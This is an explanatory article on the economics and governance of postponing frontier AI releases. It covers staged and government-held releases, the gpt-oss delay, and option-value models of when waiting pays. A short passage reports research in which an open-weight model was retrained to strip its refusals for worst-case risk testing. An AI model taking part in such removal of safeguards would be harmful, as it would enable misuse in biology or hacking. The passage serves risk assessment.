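# Whether the option to postpone frontier AI releases helps or harms society

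## What postponing a frontier AI release means

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model whose capabilities match or approach the most advanced of its time. It can write, program, analyse images or operate a computer. Building a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, so only a few companies do it. Postponing a release means finishing such a model and then keeping it from some or all outside users for a time. The *postponement option* is the right, but not the duty, to release a finished model later instead of now. Developers have used this option, and governments have begun to use it too. People disagree about whether society gains, because a delay gives the developer time to look for dangers but also keeps outside users from putting the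 model to good use.

### From training to release

Training has two main parts. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples. The result is a very large set of numbers, the model's *weights* or parameters, which fix how it responds. In post-training the developer refines those weights, for instance by rewarding good answers, and alternates this with tests until the model behaves as intended. From then on the model is finished in the sense that matters here, and what remains is to decide who may use it. Access usually widens in this order:

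1. Internal use. The developer's own staff and software work with the model.
2. Limited access. A few outsiders get it, such as safety testers, security firms or selected customers.
3. Hosted release. The public can use the model, but it runs on servers that the developer controls.
4. Open weights. The developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download.

Many developers never take the fourth step, and some go to it almost directly from the first. A developer can wait before any step, but waiting does not reverse the earlier ones. A model can therefore be postponed for the public while its developer already uses it, for example to write code. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, starts from the expectation that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that build them. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and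 colleagues (2026) found that developers had become more open about external releases in recent years, but that their rules for internal ones remained largely unknown.

### Holding back a model and slowing development

The best-known call for delay in AI, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023), concerned training, not release. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A lab could have complied and still released every model it had already finished. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not agree quickly.

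A postponed release differs from a training pause because the lab keeps training while the public waits. The developer can study the finished model it is worried about, whereas a training pause leaves it with no new model to examine. Its own tools can also improve beyond what everyone else has, which a training pause would prevent. The two can happen together, since a company that earns nothing from a model for a year has less money to train the next one, but neither implies the other.

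The 2023 letter gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but no lab stopped. Six months later Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were caught in a "race to the bottom". The 2026 proposals to "pace the frontier", which 1,224 AI workers had backed by the time Semafor reported on their petition, like the letter, concern development. In October 2026 an opinion piece in the Observer argued for pacing deployment instead, and compared AI models to drugs, which companies keep inventing while regulators control what reaches the pharmacy. The comparison is useful only up to a point, because an AI developer may well run its business on a model it has not released, which a drug company does not normally do with a compound still in trials.

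### Who holds the right to wait

By default, the developer decides whether to postpone a release, since it has the only copy of the model. Some developers have promised in advance how they will make that decision, using a *pause clause*, which is a rule in a developer's own policy on when it will stop training or releasing models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as of late 2025 Meta's policy ruled out releasing a model that it rated a "High" risk and required it to stop development at "Critical". OpenAI's policy required a halt to further development at its own "Critical" level until safeguards met a set standard. The decision still belongs to the developer, because it writes the clause, judges whether a model has triggered it, and can rewrite it.

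In a *staged release*, the developer gives the model to a few groups first and then widens access in steps, deciding before each step whether to continue. The classic example is OpenAI's GPT-2, and a recent one is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which went first to selected defenders of software. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the staged release of GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, then a wider circle got access through the developer's servers. The developer released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, co-wrote the framework, so this is partly a developer's account of its own conduct. The framework recommends staged or restricted release for models with tolerable risks, and suspension or postponement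 for models that cross a red line.

In a *government hold*, the right to postpone belongs to a public authority, which orders or requests that a release wait or stop. For the developer, this is a constraint rather than an option. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes one version that exists mostly as a proposal, in which a regulator would eventually authorise the deployment of high-risk models on the basis of independent tests and could demand more tests or training first. Governments took a larger part in practice in 2026, most visibly in the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It is not always clear whether a government is giving an order or only holding talks. According to *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that the company had made "many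 changes" during talks with the Trump administration before releasing its newest models. Altman did not say what the changes were.

### What withdrawal cannot undo

The case for waiting depends heavily on the claim that some releases are irreversible, but releases differ in how reversible they are. After a hosted release, the developer can watch for misuse, change the safeguards for every user at once, or switch the model off, none of which is possible after an open-weight release. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Repairs to an open-weight model reach only users who install them, and a skilled opponent can remove safeguards built into the weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained an OpenAI open-weight model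 further, rewarding compliance. The model then refused almost none of their unsafe requests and kept its general abilities.

Switching off a hosted model does not undo all the effects of its release. Users keep the outputs they have saved, which can be used to train other models. In *distillation*, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples, and the method works even when the teacher's weights are secret. The student rarely equals the teacher, but it keeps the capability it has gained after the teacher is withdrawn. Withdrawal also cannot reverse completed attacks. If someone has used the model to break into a hospital's network and steal patient records, closing the account will not recover them.

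Rivals' reactions to a release are also hard to reverse. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025, other Chinese developers followed with open models of their own, and Altman conceded that OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" about openness (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). Even if DeepSeek could have recalled every copy of R1, its competitors would hardly have gone back to their old plans.

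An *irreversible release* is one whose main effects the developer cannot undo by withdrawing the model. Publishing a frontier model's weights is nearly always irreversible. A hosted release can be too, depending on what people do with the model before the developer cuts off their access.

### OpenAI's open-weight model, summer 2025

OpenAI planned to release an open-weight model, its first since GPT-2, in June 2025, but postponed it twice. The first delay was unrelated to safety. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025) quotes Altman as saying that the company's researchers had found something "unexpected and quite amazing". On 11 July, days before the new date, Altman announced a second delay so that the company could run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas". He did not know how long this would take, and explained that weights "can't be pulled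 back" once they are out (The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025)).

OpenAI may also have had other motives for the delay. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released a strong open-weight model called Kimi K2 on the same day. Gizmodo (2025) reported rumours, which OpenAI did not confirm, that the company feared the comparison or had found a technical fault.

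The model came out on 5 August under the name gpt-oss, about three weeks behind schedule. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company could not add safeguards or revoke access after publication, and says that it therefore tried to determine beforehand whether an attacker could retrain the model until it became highly dangerous in biology or hacking, and whether it would add much to what other open models already offered.

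To find out, Wallace and colleagues modified gpt-oss as an expert attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars might. They removed the model's refusals and trained it separately on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking puzzles. In biology, the altered model did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's own tests. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" danger level. The altered model generally beat other open models by a small margin, but the researchers had not given those models the same treatment, so the margin probably overstates what gpt-oss added. OpenAI's internal safety advisers reviewed the work and agreed that the model fell short of "High".

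It is hard to tell how much of this evidence the delay made possible. One outside round of biology testing was complete before Kimi K2 appeared, and so before or around the day of Altman's announcement. The comparisons with Kimi K2 can hardly have been made before that day, so at least some of the evidence seems to have been produced during the delay.

### Collective welfare and the with-and-without test

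To say whether society gained from those weeks one needs a measure. *Collective welfare* means expected benefits minus expected harms, summed over everyone affected and not only the developer. It covers users and paying customers, but also people who never touch the model and whom it helps to protect or to attack, in any country. The developer's profits count as well, once, alongside everybody else's gains. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, writes the sum for a given release policy as

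W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b(t) is the flow of benefits at time t and H(t) is the flow of harms. The discount rate ρ sets how much less later effects count than present ones, and I is a one-time deduction for losses that persist because nobody can recall the model. A private developer instead maximises π − χJ, where π is its profit, J is the discounted total of harm, and χ is the share of that harm the developer bears. If χ is one tenth, the developer ignores nine tenths of the harm, which favours releasing too early. But its profit also excludes whatever users gain beyond the price they pay, which can favour releasing too late.

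The formula makes the measure look more precise than it is. Ziosi and colleagues point out that AI risks include economic loss, physical injury, manipulation and violations of rights, which may not fit on one scale. Who gains and who loses also makes no difference to the sum. The result depends heavily on the discount rate, ρ. Commey uses an illustrative value of 0.35 a year, at which a harm ten years away counts for about 3 percent of the same harm today. Anyone who thinks that people in ten years matter as much as people now should want a far lower rate.

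With welfare defined, the test of a postponement option is a subtraction:

value of the option = expected welfare if the option exists − expected welfare if it does not

Without the option to postpone, a developer must release a model as soon as it is finished or never release it. Judging whether the option helps or harms society means comparing outcomes with and without it, including the effects of everything people do because they know whether it exists. This test therefore differs from asking whether one delay was wise, which only compares waiting with releasing a finished model and assumes everyone else behaves the same either way.

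Whether individual delays are wise does not settle whether the option to delay helps society, as two examples with invented numbers show. Suppose a developer delays ten models. Nine of the delays are pointless and each does society 1 unit of harm, while the tenth prevents a disaster that would have done 20. The option produced a net benefit of 11 units, even though nine of the ten delays were unwise. Now suppose that each of ten delays does 1 unit of good, but that the developer trained more dangerous models than it otherwise would have because it knew it could always hold a model back at the end, which added 15 units of expected harm. Society would have been 5 units better off without the option, even though every delay was wise.

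For gpt-oss, the narrow question is whether the chance of extra tests finding something bad justified about three weeks without the model. The tests found nothing bad, but that alone does not make the delay a mistake, just as a year without a fire does not make insurance a mistake. The wider question is harder because it depends on what OpenAI would have done without the right to wait. It would have had to publish in mid-July or not at all, so it might have started its tests earlier, published with fewer of them, or never built an open-weight model.

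## When the right to wait is worth having for a single decision-maker

The with-and-without test is easiest to apply when only one party is involved, such as a decision-maker that owns a finished model, wants to maximise collective welfare and has no rivals who might react to its choices. Economists worked out the value of waiting for this kind of decision-maker in the 1970s, although their examples were land and roads.

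### Irreversible decisions about land and factories

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied activities whose environmental costs are uncertain. Fisher (1997) sets out the simplest version of the problem in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. A planner can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods, but cannot restore it once it is developed. Before the second period, the planner learns how much each use will be worth. A conventional cost-benefit analysis replaces the uncertain future benefits with their average and recommends development if the average favours it. This understates the case for preservation, because a planner who has preserved the land can decide whether to develop it after learning the actual benefits. Fisher says that he and "generations of benefit/cost analysts"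 have made this mistake.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined the same problem in plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who work with averages make irreversible decisions too often. This holds even for risk-neutral planners, who value a gamble at its average payoff, so the argument for waiting does not depend on a dislike of risk.

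Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, developed the idea for firms. In their best-known example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today, and next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773 in today's money, even though the firm gives up the first year's sale. The right to delay is therefore worth $173. It resembles a call option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price and is used only if the share turns out to be worth more than that.

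Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave the general rule that a decision-maker should commit to an irreversible project only when deferring it costs more than the information from waiting is worth. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until a project's benefits are twice its costs. That ratio comes from commercial projects whose values fluctuate continuously, and there is no reason to expect the same ratio for an AI release.

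### A release decision in two periods

Suppose a developer has finished a model that is safe with probability 0.8 (the numbers in this example are invented). A safe model yields 10 units of welfare in each of two periods. A dangerous one yields nothing and causes a one-time loss of 60, no matter when it is released. If the developer waits one period, a perfect test will show whether the model is safe. Welfare counts equally in both periods.

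| Choice | If the model is safe (0.8) | If it is dangerous (0.2) | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 | −60 | 16 − 12 = 4 |
| Wait, then release only if it passes | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is the best choice, even though the model is probably safe and releasing it now would do more good than harm on average. By waiting, the developer gives up 8 units of expected benefit (0.8 × 10) but avoids 12 units of expected loss (0.2 × 60). Without the right to wait, it would have to choose between releasing now and never releasing, and would release now for an expected value of 4 units. Waiting has an expected value of 8 units (4 − 8 + 12), so the right to wait is worth 8 − 4 = 4 units.

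Economists also use "option value" for a different quantity, Arrow and Fisher's *quasi-option value*, which is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait. A developer that waited and learned nothing would expect 8 − 12 = −4 from releasing in the second period, so it would keep the model back and end with 0. Learning raises the result from 0 to 8, so the quasi-option value is 8. Fisher thought that this measure and Dixit and Pindyck's were equivalent, but *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) shows that they generally differ. The with-and-without test requires Dixit and Pindyck's measure, which is the net gain from being able to wait, here 4.

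The quasi-option value can still correct an analysis that ignores learning. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a shadow tax on acting at once. An analyst who ignores learning scores immediate release at 4 and holding back at 0. Subtracting the tax of 8 lowers the score for release to -4, so the analyst correctly waits. But the tax can also be positive when waiting is a mistake. If a safe model yielded 20 per period instead of 10, the tax would rise to 12, yet releasing now would be worth 20 and waiting only 16. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher's original article, which makes the same point that irreversibility counts against an action but does not rule it out.

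All these comparisons follow from one condition. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, q the probability that the test catches a dangerous model, L the loss from releasing one, and b the benefit of a safe model per period. If the test never fails a safe model, waiting beats releasing now when

p × q × L > (1 − p) × b

The left side is the expected loss the test prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit lost to the delay. This is Bernanke's rule with its terms specified. The condition assumes that the developer would release a model that passed, which it should do whenever the test is good enough to make waiting worthwhile.

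By the same condition, if the test is perfect and the other numbers are unchanged, the developer does better to release now once the probability of danger falls below one in seven. The right to wait is worth most, 7.5 units, when that probability is one in four, the point at which immediate release breaks even. The right is worth little or nothing when the model is almost certainly safe, because the developer will not use it, or when the model is almost certainly dangerous, because waiting gains little over never releasing the model.

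Rarer but larger disasters strengthen the case for waiting, even if the average payoff from release stays the same. Suppose the probability of danger is 0.1 instead of 0.2 and the loss is 140 instead of 60. Immediate release is still worth 4, but the value of waiting rises to 9, because the test prevents the disaster whatever its size and the model is more likely to pass. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, derives a similar result for companies deciding when to adopt AI. If the future becomes more uncertain but its average stays the same, the value of waiting rises or stays the same, and the value of immediate adoption does not change.

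### How good the test has to be

No real test of a frontier model is perfect. If the test catches a dangerous model with probability q and raises no false alarms, waiting and then releasing the model only if it passes is worth 8 − 12(1 − q). The developer can also choose not to release, so waiting is worth the larger of that figure and 0. Waiting beats immediate release only when q exceeds two thirds.

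A test that catches half of all dangerous models is therefore not worth waiting for, because waiting is worth 2 and releasing now is worth 4. The developer learns something from the test but loses half of the model's useful life by waiting for it. If the test caught less than a third of dangerous models, the developer would withhold even a model that had passed, because the remaining danger would outweigh one period of benefits.

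False alarms also make waiting less attractive, so showing that a test catches dangerous models is not enough to justify a delay. If the test catches every dangerous model but also fails half of the safe ones, waiting is worth 4, the same as releasing now. If it catches 90 percent of dangerous models, waiting is worthwhile only with a false-alarm rate of up to 35 percent.

With these figures, raising the detection rate from 70 to 90 percent adds 2.4 units to the value of waiting, so a better test is worth buying if it costs less than that. Tewari reaches a comparable conclusion about pilots, in which a company tries out an AI system on a small scale before it commits. A pilot is better than waiting when the capability the company gains is worth more than the pilot costs. The parallel is loose, because Tewari's companies are learning how to use a technology, while a developer deciding on a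 release wants to know whether it is dangerous. In both cases, though, time has no value unless someone uses it to learn something. The OECD lists the chance to gather new information as a third requirement for a quasi-option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

Waiting can also help because the action itself may improve in the meantime, as the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* mentions. If the developer could repair a dangerous model during the delay, it would have a safe model to release in every case, and waiting would be worth 10 instead of 8.

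The condition shows roughly what OpenAI had to believe to justify delaying gpt-oss in July 2025. A three-week delay forgoes about 6 percent of a year's benefits. If the extra tests had a 1 percent chance of catching a real danger, the delay was worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model would have done harm equal to nearly six years of a safe model's benefits. That is a lot to believe about gpt-oss, which turned out to add little to what other open models offered, but it is not absurd, because the technology might help someone make a biological weapon.

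### What withdrawal changes

So far we have assumed that the developer can do nothing to reduce the loss of 60. If it instead offers the model through its own servers and can shut it off quickly enough to cap the loss at 15, releasing now is worth 16 − 3 = 13. Waiting for a perfect test is still worth 8, so the developer should release now. The two choices are equally good, at 8, when the loss is 40, and waiting is better only above that.

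Even an unreliable off switch can change the decision. If the switch limits the loss to 15 when it works and the loss is 60 when it fails, immediate release is the better choice as long as the switch works at least 45 percent of the time. To limit the loss, the developer must notice the danger and act before most of the harm is done. A company that can cut off access within minutes but takes a year to discover the misuse still faces nearly the full loss.

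The same developer can therefore have good reason to offer a model on its servers today but hold back the weights, even though the chance of danger is the same in both cases. So in the baseline of Commey's welfare model, the one-time deduction for lasting losses is positive for open weights and zero for hosted access. Commey acknowledges that a hosted service can also cause lasting losses, for instance if an intruder compromises the provider or a political faction takes control of it.

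Developers also make many decisions that are much easier to reverse than either kind of release. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models AI companies as holding two options at once: a cheap, reversible "patch" and a costlier, harder-to-reverse "pivot", such as a new base model. This framework explains why companies make small updates often and big changes rarely. But it covers only the value of the firm, so it can't show whether this pattern is good for anyone else.

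### Why an extra option cannot hurt a lone chooser

When withdrawal caps the loss at 15, waiting is 5 units worse than releasing now. The right to wait still does no harm, because the developer does not use it. Traeger says the option to postpone cannot reduce expected welfare because it is not an obligation. A duty to wait would make the outcome 5 units worse. The distinction between an option and a duty also matters when a government can require a delay.

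The option to wait is worth at least zero to a decision-maker who picks the best available course. Let R be the expected welfare from releasing now, N from never releasing and W from waiting. Without the option, the decision-maker gets the larger of R and N. With it, they get the largest of R, N and W, which cannot be lower because R and N are still available.

Free information cannot hurt this chooser either, as Fisher shows with Jensen's inequality. In the second period the developer can release or hold back. Without new information it must pick the course with the better average. With information it can pick the better course in each case, and the average of the best results is at least as high as the best average:

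E[max(release, hold back)] ≥ max(E[release], E[hold back])

In the example, the left side is 8 and the right side is 0. The two sides are equal when no test result would change the decision.

Both results rest on assumptions that actual releases often violate. They assume that the option costs nothing to keep, but a developer has to pay to guard an unreleased model against theft. They also assume that the chooser acts on what it learns. Suppose our developer waits for the test and then releases the model whatever the result. A rational chooser would not do this, but an organisation that has already announced a release date might. The developer ends up with 8 − 12 = −4, which is 8 units worse than releasing at once and 4 units worse than never releasing.

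The remaining assumptions concern other people. The chooser must bear all the effects of its decision, or at least weigh them as if it did. A company that bears only part of the harm will judge the same delay differently. The existence of the option must also not change what anyone else does, such as how fast a rival develops its own model or how dangerous a model the developer trains. If it does, R and N are no longer the same with and without the option, and the proof fails at its first step. This happened in the example of the developer that trained riskier models because it knew it could hold them back.

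Information can do damage for a similar reason when others can see it. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) studies situations such as bank runs, in which people's beliefs about an institution can lead them to act in ways that destroy it. Near the point of collapse, news that widens the spread of people's beliefs makes collapse more likely, and since nobody can undo the failure, the institution may rationally prefer to reveal less. A developer whose investors would pull out after one alarming test result has a similar reason not to run the test. This does not contradict Jensen's inequality, which covers a chooser who learns in private and whose beliefs don't affect anyone else's behaviour.

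### When better information later justifies caution now

In the two-period example, the more a society expects to learn about a danger, the more careful it should be today, because a better test raises the value of waiting and leaves the value of releasing now unchanged. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) shows that this relationship does not hold in general.

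Gollier and colleagues study the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration expressed by saying that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. They imagine a good that people consume in two periods and that may prove toxic. The damage grows with the total amount, including whatever remains from the first period. Between the periods, scientists may learn how toxic the good is. They compare two societies that face the same initial risk and differ only in how much their scientists will learn, and ask whether the one that expects to learn more should consume less in the first period.

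Expecting good information has two opposing effects on how much a society consumes today. The society can expect to be better off because it will adapt its later consumption to the facts, so it has less reason to hold back now. Gollier and colleagues call this a wealth effect. But adapting also makes its future consumption more variable, because it will consume much more after good news than after bad news. The precautionary effect is that a society that likes to build up a reserve against an uncertain future will therefore consume less today.

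Which effect is stronger depends on the shape of the utility function v, which describes how much people gain from additional consumption. Economists measure risk aversion by A = −v″/v′ and *prudence*, the strength of the wish to save against future risks, by P = −v‴/v″. Better information later justifies lower consumption now only if

P ≥ 2A

that is, if prudence is at least twice risk aversion. When the damage can take only two values, or the risk is small, this condition is sufficient as well.

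In the utility functions economists use most, relative risk aversion is a constant γ, so A equals γ/x and P equals (γ + 1)/x at consumption level x. The condition then reduces to γ ≤ 1. According to Gollier and colleagues, estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, and explaining the high historical returns on shares requires a value of about 30. If the estimates above 1 are right, the prospect of better science is a reason to consume more of the suspect good today, at least as long as society can reverse course.

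The result changes when Gollier and colleagues add an irreversibility constraint, under which society cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. In their calculations with γ = 0.5, moving from no information to the most informative signal they consider cuts first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint, and to less than 2 with it. With γ = 1, information has no effect until it is good enough for the constraint to matter, then reduces consumption. With γ = 2, the two effects conflict, and consumption falls over one range of signal quality and rises over another.

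Later work has not restored the simple rule. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) concludes that only a restricted class of preferences seems to support precaution whatever the signal. In *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier and Treich accept that irreversibility favours caution but find that, because of the other effects, the overall prescription has a weak economic basis. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more favourable, finding that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, although it fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

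The two-period example avoids these complications because the developer either releases the model or does not, and because units of welfare simply add up. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, had already warned that some conclusions about option value need modification when the chooser can pick any level of development between none and full. Publishing weights is close to the all-or-nothing case, since a developer cannot publish them partially or retract them, so the prospect of a better test strengthens the argument for withholding them. Hosted access is more like the toxic good. The developer can choose how many people to admit and can narrow access later, but some of the harm accumulates, for example through outputs that users have saved. With hosted access, a developer that expects a much better test next year may be right to admit more users now, because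 it will know when to stop.

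## Whether dangers are learned by waiting or by use

In the two-period example, the developer waits and then gets a test result. Economists who study AI disagree about whether developers learn about real dangers this way. *Learning by waiting* means learning about a model's dangers through time and testing, without wide use. *Learning by use* means learning what can be found out only when many people use the model. Postponing a release allows the first but delays the second, so if a model's dangers appear only in wide use, its developer will know little more about them at the end of a delay than at the start.

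### Risks that time reveals

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster comes at a random date, and some of the sectors that have switched by then cannot switch back. Society starts with an estimate of the probability that a disaster is coming and lowers it each year that passes without one. The date does not depend on how many sectors have switched, so society learns about the danger equally fast whether it has adopted the technology everywhere or not at all.

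In their numerical example, a planner should switch a sector once

Q_N − Q_O > pλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_O and Q_N are the sector's yearly output with the old and new technology, and g_O and g_N are their growth rates. If a disaster is coming, λ is its yearly rate of arrival, η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and δ is the damage as a multiple of the sector's new output. The discount rate is ρ. The left side is what the sector gains by switching now. The right side is the yearly chance that a disaster arrives and the sector cannot switch back, multiplied by the loss from being stuck with the new technology forever. As years pass without a disaster, p falls and the new technology's advantage grows, so the condition holds first in sectors where the damage would be small and later in more dangerous ones. Adoption should therefore be gradual, even for a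 risk-neutral planner, because if every sector switched at once, a disaster would leave many of them unable to switch back.

It can be better to adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly, because its damage grows along with its abilities. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the present value of a stream of damage is 71 times the first year's damage if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8 percent. The faster growth makes being trapped with the technology about seven times as harmful, while the gain from switching a year earlier is still one year's extra output. Fast growth also puts most of the technology's benefits in the distant future, where a short delay now hardly affects them.

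Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, damage of one to five times a sector's output, and even odds of being able to switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. But the first sectors switch sooner when growth is faster, after about 9 years instead of 18 by their formula, because a fast-growing technology is worth having sooner. Their proof that faster growth reduces adoption applies only after a certain date.

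Much of this slowness comes from the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old, which does not suit a finished frontier model. If it started 50 percent better, about 12 percent of sectors would switch on the first day under the same formula at the lower growth rate, and about 2 percent at the higher. The growth result also reverses in sectors where a disaster would destroy less than the technology produces, so faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner in those sectors.

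The case for waiting depends most on the assumption that people can learn about a technology's dangers without using it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by noting that people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread. They also acknowledge that early adoption might teach society something, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

### Harms that only use reveals

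*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the opposite assumption, that society learns about AI's harms by using it. In the model, a planner chooses how widely society adopts AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b per period, but with probability p it also does damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of society that has adopted it, so a planner who allows no adoption learns nothing.

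Suppose first that society can reverse adoption. Full adoption yields b − pd on average in the first period. In the second, society keeps the technology only if no harm has appeared, which is worth (1 − p)b. If both periods count equally, adopting at once is worthwhile when

p < 2b/(b + d)

If the damage is four times the benefit, a planner who could not learn would adopt only if the probability of harm was below 25 percent. A planner who learns by use should adopt at any probability up to 40 percent. (Gans's draft prints a different threshold, but its algebra gives this one.) Between 25 and 40 percent, society should accept an expected loss today for what it will learn.

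If society cannot reverse adoption, every early user also adds to the later damage. With the same numbers, an optimistic planner who sees a 20 percent probability of harm should therefore start with two thirds of society instead of everyone. A moderately pessimistic planner who sees a 28 percent probability and learns by use still has reason to experiment, starting with about 43 percent of society, whereas one who could not learn would adopt nothing.

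Gans calls the alternative "lab learning" and compares both kinds of learning with the case of a planner who cannot learn. An optimist here is someone who would adopt if there were nothing to learn.

| How society learns | If it can reverse adoption | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By use | Adopt sooner | Optimists adopt less at first, moderate pessimists more |
| By waiting | No change | Optimists adopt less at first, pessimists do not change |

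Waiting to learn makes sense only in the right-hand column. If adoption can be reversed and a laboratory is studying the dangers anyway, society may as well use the technology until the laboratory reports its findings.

The argument for adopting sooner is weaker than it looks when the dangers are extreme. In this two-period version, learning by use can at most double the probability of harm that a planner should accept. When the damage is 100 times the benefit, the highest acceptable probability rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent. Gans also assumes that harm accumulates while people use the technology and stops when they stop. But if a company discovers a biological danger because someone has started an epidemic, it has learned too late to act.

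### Trials with a limited group

Society can also learn from a small group of users. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer that tries an algorithm on a few people before deciding whether to sell it to everyone. For simplicity, the model assumes that even a tiny trial reveals the harm completely. The developer also chooses how novel to make the algorithm. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its effects on other people are harder to predict.

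They found that requiring a regulator's approval for release was not enough, because developers still had an incentive to build algorithms that were too risky. Making developers pay for all the harm they cause was enough on its own, unless limited liability capped their losses. A developer that can lose only its assets will ignore any damage beyond their value. Even with such a cap, compulsory trials combined with liability came close to the best outcome if trials were cheap.

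In a rewritten version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reach a different conclusion because they now assume that developers can be more optimistic than the regulator. A developer that thinks harm is impossible expects to pay no damages, so liability does not restrain it. The regulator could instead charge a tax before release, adjusted for each developer's optimism. But the regulator cannot observe that optimism, and developers would pretend to be pessimists to lower the tax.

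Guerreiro and colleagues propose a rule with two stages. If the expected harm is small compared with the benefit, the regulator allows release at once. Otherwise it limits the developer to a trial, then either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, and the rule still works when liability is limited.

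The size of the trial matters, because the people in it can cause harm to others. Guerreiro and colleagues suppose that a trial with m users is informative with probability (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number that guarantees an answer and α is below 1. The best size, up to a maximum of κ, is

m = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α))

N is the population, and Λ is the expected later gain from information divided by the expected net harm of admitting one more user now. Suppose α is one half and only a trial on the whole population is certain to give an answer. A regulator with Λ = 0.2 would then admit 1 percent of people and have a 10 percent chance of learning something. A developer that bears little of the harm might have Λ = 1 and admit 25 percent, so an unregulated developer in this model tests on too many people.

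The claim that the two-stage rule is optimal needs two qualifications. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so if the regulator is too fearful, the rule will be too cautious. They also start from an algorithm that already exists, which leaves out the choice of how risky an algorithm to build. That choice is why the approval requirement failed in their 2023 model. A regulator that approves models one at a time may still face a riskier set of models than it would like.

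Trials lose their purpose when the first release is irreversible. In that case, Guerreiro and colleagues would have the regulator permit algorithms whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest. Open-weight models can still be tried reversibly if the developer first runs them on its own servers, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as a real example of a developer choosing a limited trial. When they first presented their work, many people thought it implausible that a company would do this. The example is imperfect because Anthropic gave the model to people who defend software, and learning was not the only purpose of the release.

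### A speed limit for technology

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning by waiting and learning by use in one model. They describe a technology by the date and by its level, which could be the number of users or the amount of computing power behind it. Over time, the developer can raise the level or keep it the same, but can never lower it. The developer learns both from raising the level and from the passage of time. A developer that has served a few users for three years and one that has served millions for a month know different things, and neither necessarily knows more. Some facts require both scale and time to learn, such as a side effect that appears only after many people have used the technology for years.

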